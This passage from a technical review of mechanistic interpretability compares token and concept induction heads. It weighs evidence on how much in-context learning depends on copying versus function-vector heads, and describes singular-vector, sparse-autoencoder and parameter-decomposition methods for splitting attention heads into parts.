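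### One mechanism or two?

Both kinds of head find a match earlier in the text and copy something from there. They may differ only in which position they attend to. In "cardinals", the token "inals" holds the meaning of the whole word and "card" doesn't, so a head could copy the meaning just by attending to "inals".

The lens results count against this explanation. When both groups' OV matrices are applied to the same vectors, with no attention involved, the two groups extract different information. The heads must therefore differ in what they move as well as where they attend. But both groups could still use the same basic algorithm, with one group operating on tokens and the other on words.

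The groups also overlap, since every model has a few heads that rank in the top 64 on both scores. Among the very highest-scoring heads, the overlap is greater in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b than in the Llama models. "Token head" and "concept head" are best understood as names for the two ends of a range, and most of the evidence for a clean separation comes from the Llama models.

The overlap could arise because concept heads begin as token heads and change during training. Concept heads learn to attend to the ends of words as training proceeds. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) found that a multilingual model had learned to copy words by about 8 billion training tokens and learned to translate later. Other researchers have found that some heads with high prefix-matching scores early in training later help perform a task, but this evidence is correlational.

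*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether token copying has to come first. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors wherever a token completed a pair that had already occurred in the text. When "cardinals" appears a second time, for example, errors on "inals" are ignored because it has already followed "card". This removed most of the reward for token induction. Accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than in an ordinary model, and only one head reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at any point, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

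Concept heads still developed, and word translation was slightly more accurate, at 6.1% compared with 4.3%. Concept heads therefore don't require strong token copying. However, the translation scores are too low to show much about how well those heads work. Some prefix matching also remained, so a weaker form of token induction could still help concept heads develop.

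## How much of in-context learning is copying

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Its simplest form is continuing a repeated phrase. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. Later experiments seem to contradict this proposal, partly because the researchers measured different things.

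### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning more commonly means few-shot learning. A prompt gives several examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to continue with "Cairo". Researchers measure how often it gets the answer right.

Olsson and colleagues used the other meaning, that a model predicts tokens better as the preceding text gets longer. They compared the average loss on the 50th token of a text with the average loss on the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call the drop in loss the token-loss difference, to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

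Copying alone could produce a drop of that size. In the training text that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. If copying lowered the loss by 1.2 nats on a third of later tokens and left it unchanged on the rest, the average would fall by 0.4 nats. But literal copying can't produce "Cairo", because that word isn't in the prompt.

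The two measures also vary differently with model size. Few-shot accuracy generally improves as models grow, but Olsson and colleagues found a token-loss difference of about 0.4 nats in models ranging from one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. The token-loss difference is therefore not a good measure of few-shot skill.

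### The 2022 argument

Besides heads that copy literally, the 2022 proposal includes heads that find a similar token and predict something similar to what followed it. Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments for the proposal, based on 34 models and more than 50,000 head ablations, and graded the strength of each. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning.

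| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both together | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | no grade |
| Some induction heads also perform abstract tasks | no grade | plausibility |
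| The mechanism explains why they should help | weak, mechanistic | no grade |
| Large models behave like small ones | no grade | analogy |

Their overall grade was "strong, causal" for small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" for large ones.

The first argument concerns a period of training called the phase change. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. None of this happened in one-layer models. Induction heads would also explain two changes in the models' predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book. The models got better at finishing "Dursleys", which had occurred before, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

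Timing can't establish the cause, though. Olsson and colleagues point out that this may be when models learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction and many other mechanisms possible at once. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the two changes might be further apart than they appear.

The second argument addresses the general-composition explanation, at least in small models. Olsson and colleagues built "smeared key" models, in which each head blends the key at every position with the key before it:

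$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1} .$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In A B C A, the key at B's position includes information about the first A, so an induction head doesn't need a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. A one-layer model has no later heads to combine with earlier ones, so general composition can't explain its improvement. Access to the previous token seems to be enough to produce it. Olsson and colleagues call induction heads the "minimal mechanism" for the improvement, and caution that larger models may have other mechanisms.

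The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablation. Removing heads one at a time showed that induction heads account for almost all of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. In small models with MLPs, some of the effect could come from interactions between heads and MLPs, and in one six-layer model, removing a particular induction head increased the difference instead of reducing it. The paper includes no ablations of the large models.

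For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the tests on random tokens and also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20. Another head was tested on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. At each colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. These examples show that the same head can do both literal and looser matching, but a few chosen cases can't show how much a model relies on such heads.

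The fifth argument is that a head which finds earlier matches and copies what followed should help more as the text provides more matches. This is a convincing reason to expect some contribution, but it doesn't establish how large. The final argument extrapolates from small models to large ones, because both go through the same changes in training and no measurement shows a new mechanism taking over. However, the main measurement of in-context learning was the token-loss difference, which a new few-shot mechanism might hardly affect.

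### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing ablations but measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

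In one task, the prompt gave ten labelled four-letter sequences, and the model had to label another. The label was "Foo" if two letters alternated (X H X H) and "Bar" if they didn't. Other tasks used pairs of words from fixed categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table shows accuracy in Llama-3-8B, where 3% of the heads is about 31.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
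|---|---|---|---|---|
| alternating letters, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| word categories, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| word categories, 4 labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy with two labels and 25% with four. InternLM2-20B usually lost less. For example, its accuracy on alternating letters fell from 88.1% to 72.5% with the top 3% removed.

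Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task the reduction was 113%, so the examples now slightly lowered accuracy. On hate-speech detection, removing the top heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

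In these tasks, the right label appeared in the prompt, so a head could help by finding a similar example and copying its label. Matching exact words was not enough to find one in the two-label word tasks, because the prompt for "mango shark" never included an example like "mango monkey". But the head could still copy the label word for word. The results therefore show that high-scoring heads matter for labelling from examples, but they don't show that these heads matter when the answer is not in the prompt.

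Crosbie and Shutova tested which behaviour of these heads mattered by leaving the heads in place but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. In most settings, this damaged Llama-3-8B about as much as removing the heads did, and it damaged InternLM2-20B more, so the heads do depend on that attention pattern. But every label follows a colon, so blocking the pattern also stops the final colon from attending to the earlier labels. A head needs to attend to those labels whether it copies one of them or uses them to infer the task.

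### Function-vector heads

Heads of the second kind exist. A function-vector head writes an encoding of the task, such as "give the capital", which later parts of the model apply to the question. Yin and Steinhardt looked for them with a test that Todd and colleagues had introduced in 2024:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task $t$ and average the head's output. Call the average $\bar a_t$.
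2. Take prompts for the same task and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output with $\bar a_t$ and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises.

If $\tilde x$ is a shuffled prompt and $a$ is the head's output, the score is the average of

$$p(y \mid \tilde x,\ a := \bar a_t) - p(y \mid \tilde x) .$$

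As with the average outputs of the translation heads, any rise must come mainly from information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by function-vector score with the top 2% by prefix-matching score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores are still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing many heads with high induction scores may therefore also remove heads that encode tasks.

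They dealt with this by removing the highest-scoring heads of one kind while keeping the top 2% of the other kind. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| induction, sparing function-vector | about the same as removing random heads, above 1 billion parameters | larger reduction, above 345 million parameters |
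| function-vector, sparing induction | large drop | smaller reduction |

Each kind of head matters more on a different measure, which resolves much of the disagreement with the 2022 paper. Model size also matters, since the two kinds had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model and the gap between them widened as models grew.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. They are selected for their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads are selected for their attention patterns on random tokens, so we should expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, which prevents direct leakage but doesn't remove this advantage. The function-vector heads left intact also have fairly high induction scores, so they might compensate by doing some of the matching themselves.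 The experiment is therefore good evidence that large models can do these tasks without the heads that specialise in induction, but it doesn't show whether function-vector heads use something like induction to identify the task.

It also doesn't fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. They didn't spare function-vector heads, which may account for part of the damage, but copying a label also gives the answer in their tasks. Repeating the tasks with the function-vector heads spared would separate the two explanations.

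Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the sparing experiment on three models of about 3 billion parameters: a standard model, a grown model that began with four layers and duplicated blocks of them during training, and a looped model that applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. But when they removed a larger share of heads, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the standard model did, on both measures. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two early heads. How much a model relies on induction therefore depends on its architecture as well as its size.

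#### From induction to function vectors

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no head change in the opposite direction.

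Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions throughout training, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly impairs in-context learning. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so the stepping-stone account can't explain all of them. Observing trained models also can't show whether the induction stage was necessary.

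### Training with copying discouraged

Changing how a model is trained can test whether in-context learning requires copying. Şahin and colleagues gave their model no training signal for completing repeated pairs. It developed both function-vector heads and concept induction heads, and its few-shot performance depended on the function-vector heads.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a model with copying discouraged on 34 tasks whose answers are not in the question, such as giving a capital or translating a word. Its performance differed from an ordinary model's by a statistically significant amount on 22 of these, and it did better on 13. Results varied widely from task to task, as they report in an earlier version of the paper, *In-Context Learning Without Copying*.

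| Task | Ordinary model | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| singular to plural | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| topic of a news story | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |
| person to instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

The model scored 15.8% on sentiment, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so it probably often answered with neither. Several of the tasks with large losses have few possible answers, so the examples in the prompt tend to include the right one. An ordinary model can benefit from copying on these tasks.

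Şahin and colleagues then removed every example whose label matched the correct answer. The model with copying discouraged now did better on 26 of 28 tasks. This confirms that copied labels had helped the ordinary model, but the control also puts copying at a disadvantage. In a two-label task, every remaining example has the wrong label, so a model that copies labels tends to be wrong. The 13 of 22 result more fairly reflects what the model can do in normal use.

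In the same experiment, the ordinary model's token-loss difference rose suddenly, as in 2022, while the model discouraged from copying got worse on this measure during training. Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference using only texts in which copying a repeated pair could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden rise disappeared, and both models improved gradually, by statistically indistinguishable amounts. This is strong evidence that the sudden rise comes from learning to copy, and that models learn more slowly to use context for other predictions.

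The heads that still matched prefixes in the model don't seem to have done much copying. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. The attention pattern may have survived because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as assembling words from fragments. Putting the output of a trained layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model raised the untrained model's highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122, even though its later heads had learned nothing.

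A stricter version of the training also ignored errors on tokens similar to ones that would complete a repeated pair. Random repetition accuracy fell by 89% instead of 66%, and the model beat the ordinary one on only 7 of 24 tasks. The looser kind of copying may matter for these tasks, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the loss of much ordinary training, because the stricter rule ignored errors on 52.5% of all tokens.

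The study makes it unlikely that a model must develop strong literal copying before it can learn other tasks from examples. It doesn't rule out that ordinary models use induction heads for those tasks, because when training doesn't reward one mechanism, a model may learn to rely on another.

#### The reverse experiment

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage copying instead. They inserted repeated sequences of 20 random tokens into the training text, less often as training went on, and kept the total computation the same. At 130 and 500 million parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but few-shot performance hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model did better on simple few-shot tasks such as choosing or changing words. It also had more heads with positive induction scores (12 versus 6), so at that size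 the experiment doesn't test whether extra induction heads help.

Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced few-shot accuracy by 14.6% to 22.6% in the ordinary models, and by 4.9% to 14.5% in those trained on forward copies. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra training had created backup heads. They didn't exclude function-vector heads from the removals, so part of the drop may come from heads that serve as both induction and function-vector heads. The random controls were also noisy, and one set of removals improved accuracy by 17%.

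### What is agreed and what is disputed

Few researchers dispute that induction heads do much of the copying in language models, or that the sudden rise in the token-loss difference mostly reflects copying. Induction heads also matter for few-shot tasks that consist of copying. Bajaj and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models prompts containing lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact repeat, and had the models repeat the last list. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did.

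Attention heads are only part of the mechanism, even for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from several small models and measured how well they completed copied sequences. Removing the head had a clear effect in some Pythia and OPT models but a weak one in GPT-2, and removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey likewise cites causal evidence from an attention-only model and describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

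The disagreement is about few-shot learning in large models, and part of it is over what counts as induction. Under the 2022 definition, an induction head must copy random sequences. Yin and Steinhardt's results are strong evidence against the claim that such heads do most few-shot learning in models with more than a billion parameters. A broader definition would include any head that finds a similar example and uses what followed it. Concept induction heads meet that definition, and function-vector heads might too. Induction heads in this broader sense could still do most few-shot learning, but prefix-matching scores on random tokens can't test that.

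It is also unclear how far the results extend to the largest current models. The largest model in these ablation experiments had 20 billion parameters, and the largest one trained with copying discouraged had 1 billion.

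## Units smaller than a head

The ablations of induction heads and function-vector heads were hard to interpret partly because some heads score high on both tests. One head can do several unrelated things, and a score for the whole head averages over all of them.

Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three functions. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from each line break to an earlier one, which helps the model track line width. The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each function. A head can keep its functions separate because it writes in many directions, unlike an MLP neuron, which writes in only one, so later layers can distinguish the functions by the direction of the output.

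Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that about 90% of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads do at least two jobs. They inspected the ten learned features most closely tied to each head, and all ten were closely related to each other in only 14 heads. The estimate relies on human judgement, but they confirmed one case by ablation. Head L10H2 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete the random-looking ends of picture links. Removing it changed the loss on each task more than removing any other head in its layer.

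### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition splits a head's OV matrix into at most 64 pieces:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each piece reads the source vector's component along $v_k$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. In a QK matrix, each piece instead multiplies a component of the destination vector by a component of the source vector and adds the product to the attention score.

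Suppose the vocabulary is "he", "she", "red" and "blue". Let $a$ be (he − she)/√2 and $b$ be (red − blue)/√2, and let a head's expanded OV matrix be

$$M = 4\,aa^\top - 3.6\,bb^\top .$$

| Attended token | "he" | "she" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| "she" | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| "red" | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| "blue" | 0 | 0 | +1.8 | −1.8 |

The head copies pronouns and suppresses colours. Its nonzero eigenvalues are 4 and −3.6, so its eigenvalue score is 0.4/7.6, or about 0.05, which makes it look as if the head does neither. The singular value decomposition separates the two behaviours. One piece reads $a$ and writes $a$, while the other reads $b$ and writes $-b$. (Singular values can't be negative, so the minus sign moves to the write direction.) Each piece adds $\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot u_k)$ to the trace, here 4 and −3.6.

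This works only because the two singular values differ. If both were 4, the decomposition could also return one piece that reads $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and writes $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, and another that does the reverse. These pieces add up to the same matrix, but each writes a direction perpendicular to the one it reads, so neither seems to copy or suppress anything. If the singular values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can mix the pieces in the same way. The toy induction head is the worst case, because its OV matrix has three equal singular values, so any perpendicular directions within the block it reads give a valid decomposition.

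#### What the directions look like

In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable* (2022), Millidge and Black multiplied singular vectors of GPT-2 Medium's weight matrices by the unembedding and listed the top-ranked tokens. For one head in layer 22, different directions gave words about writing, recordings, newspapers and Twitter. Another head in that layer had directions for unrelated topics, including dogs, killing, and a contrast between fire and ice. Random matrices gave no such clusters.

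The method also had clear failures. A head's strongest direction usually separated common tokens from rare ones. Most directions in the first few layers were unreadable, and the method worked much less well on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that QK matrices often match tokens regardless of what they mean, as in induction, so their directions show no topic. Near-equal singular values could be another reason, since a matrix that matches all tokens equally well has no preferred directions. Millidge and Black's published counts of readable directions are for MLP matrices, so they don't show how common such directions are in heads.

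A reader of the post also objected that applying the same decomposition to a table of which words occur in which documents produces readable topics too, so a readable cluster may reflect simple word associations and reveal little about what the head computes. Interventions are more informative. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction lowered that word's probability more than deleting other directions did, and deleting the ice direction raised it. But deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

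*Beyond Components* (2025) also splits heads and MLPs into singular directions, and reports independent computations within single heads on tasks including the name task.

### Narrow channels between heads

Singular vectors are easier to use when a known circuit suggests where to look. In the name task, four "inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small stop a name mover from attending to "John", the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues computed composition scores for one piece of an inhibition head at a time, because the whole-head score was too noisy. One piece of L8H6 composed with the name mover L9H9 far more strongly than the other 63 did, and its score was five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads each had a similar dominant piece.

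They tested these channels by setting one singular value of a head's weight matrix to zero, which removes one piece of the head and leaves the rest intact. They then measured the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the dominant piece of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although deleting L7H3's had little effect. This is a sizeable effect for removing one of 64 directions in one of four heads.

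Next, they replaced L8H10's whole output with a multiple of that piece's write direction. Shifting the multiple one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and shifting it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. Random heads and other pieces had no such effect. The channel therefore carries information about a name's position rather than its identity. Patching the inhibition channel between matched prompts shrank the gap between the two names' logits by 97.5%, leaving the model nearly undecided on average, and switched the answer in 35% of cases.

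The same channel also helps the model pick items from longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a new order, and had it name the missing one. Three directions, taken from three inhibition heads, formed a space where activations in different regions made the name mover attend to different places in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented, which may explain why the model does badly on long lists. Setting the activations to the right region raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. The researchers needed to know the answer's place in the list to choose the region, so the result shows that the channel controls the choice but does not show that the model could have found the answer unaided.

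They found no such narrow channel between previous-token heads and induction heads. That connection has to carry the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which probably requires many more directions than carrying a position in a short list.

### Learned features

Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, and a head has at most 64 pairs of them in GPT-2. A model may represent many more properties than that, in overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders look for such directions in activations recorded on text. If $f_m$ is a feature's direction, $a_{im}$ its strength at position $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ whatever the features fail to capture, then

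$$x_i = \sum_m a_{im} f_m + \varepsilon_i ,$$

and the attention score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_{im}\,a_{jn}\; f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n \;+\; \text{terms containing } \varepsilon .$$

This expansion treats the autoencoder's constant bias as one more feature. Kamath and colleagues used it to find the two separate matches behind the "Aunt Mary Sue" completion in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, were weak. If the matching pairs added 3 and 2 and the cross terms added nothing, the table of contributions would have rank 2. A single singular-vector pair could not produce that table, because it gives a rank-one table, where the product of the cross terms would have to be 6.

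To suppress the aunt-or-uncle feature in the simpler "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues changed the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the others, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

Their feature analysis and an intervention also agree with a test of the weights alone, based on QK eigenvalues. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model used "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads", which do so when they don't. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tended to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

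This more detailed description introduces reconstruction error, which affects both the query and the key in an attention score. If the features captured 90% of what a head reads at each position, they would account for only 81% of the score. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues traced the model's answer to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. They couldn't fully explain how the model had computed that feature, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

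In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use contrasts between covariances to split the query-key space into low-rank, interpretable components. They find that attention scores are high when features of the query and the key align in these components.

#### Short and long matches

Features can also describe what heads write. Kissane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the result vectors of all the heads in a layer, stacked before multiplication by $W_O$. Each feature direction therefore has a slice for each head, and the slice's relative length indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. One typical feature in a small two-layer model means "'board' comes next by induction" and is active when "black" appears again after "blackboard".

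This helped explain why GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that seem redundant. The top features of L5H1 were active only when at least two tokens matched, while those of its neighbour L5H5 mostly involved shorter matches. The researchers checked this without using the features. On random tokens, L5H1's attention to the right token rose from less than 0.3 with a one-token match to more than 0.7 with longer ones, whereas L5H5's was already 0.7 with one. They also took real text with longer matches and changed a token so that only one token still matched. L5H1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5's was still 0.43. The standard prefix-matching test would miss this difference, because nearly every match in a long repeated sequence is long.

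Kissane and colleagues also found that the position signal in the name task represents whether the repeated name first came before or after the word "and". At the second "John", they replaced the output of the two attention layers that contain induction heads with output from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the gap between the names' logits. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

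These dictionaries are incomplete as well. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the real attention outputs with their reconstructions, one layer at a time, avoided between 76% and 99% of the increase in loss that zero ablation would cause. The dictionaries also don't explain where heads attend. Multitoken transcoders, which Anthropic researchers describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, partly address this by giving each feature its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns.

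Another drawback, which Luger and colleagues point out, is that when each feature can write in only one direction, the dictionary has to split copying into many features, one for "board", another for "Sally" and so on. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such features. For a head that simply copies, the OV matrix is a shorter and better description.

### Decomposing the weights

The third approach looks for the parts in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder:

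$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \text{remainder}.$$

Unlike singular vectors, the pieces needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. Training shapes them to meet several requirements:

- They should add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible should matter for any one token. A second network estimates each piece's importance, from 0 to 1.
- Removing the unimportant pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's output unchanged.
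- Each piece should matter on as few tokens as possible, which discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs.

The third requirement is the most demanding. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3, so both have to count as important. Training includes an adversarial search for the most damaging combinations of removals.

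The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

#### Previous-token attention across heads

By the usual measure, this model has one main previous-token head, L1H1, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. In the decomposition, however, one query piece and one key piece, each important on more than 96% of tokens, combine to favour nearby positions in several heads of the layer. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces made little difference. These pieces are almost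 constantly active, which fits the earlier finding by Fittschen and colleagues that a constant vector lets previous-token heads attend by distance, regardless of the words.

How much does this show about the heads working together? In head $h$, the attention score is the following sum over query pieces $c$ and key pieces $c'$:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}^h\, x_j \approx \sum_{c,c'} (v_c^\top x_i)\,\big(u_c^{h\top} R(\Delta)\,u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(v_{c'}^\top x_j).$$

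Only the middle factor depends on the head, so one piece can describe several heads that all read the same constant direction, even if they are otherwise independent. The ablation is good evidence that the heads share an input, but weaker evidence that they form a single mechanism. The heads' OV matrices mostly read different subspaces, with overlaps near or slightly below chance. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that spreading the behaviour over several heads may let the layer move more information than one head could. Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed case in a large language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together.

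The decomposition is also fragile. An adversarial search for damaging removals raised the KL divergence from the original model's predictions to 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Pieces marked as unimportant can matter a great deal when certain combinations of them are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they expect that decompositions can be made much more robust than this.

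### Comparing the three methods

| | Singular vectors | Learned features | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they need text data? | only for testing | yes | yes |
| Are the parts unique? | yes, apart from sign, if the singular values all differ | no, they depend on the size of the dictionary | not guaranteed |
| What have interventions confirmed? | narrow channels in the name task | features that control attention and change answers | a query piece behind recent-token attention in several heads |

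Singular vectors are unique because they are required to be perpendicular, but the directions a model uses for different jobs needn't be, so uniqueness is less of an advantage than it seems. Parameter decomposition is also somewhat stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew. However, a stable count doesn't guarantee that each run finds the same pieces.

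The interventions also differ in what they test. Deleting a singular value or a parameter piece changes the model's weights. Changing a learned feature alters an activation, so the result depends partly on how well the dictionary describes that activation. Luger and colleagues propose a direct test for any method meant to find a head's parts. The test is to split a head such as the one with three jobs into three heads that each do one, then check that together they reproduce the original output.
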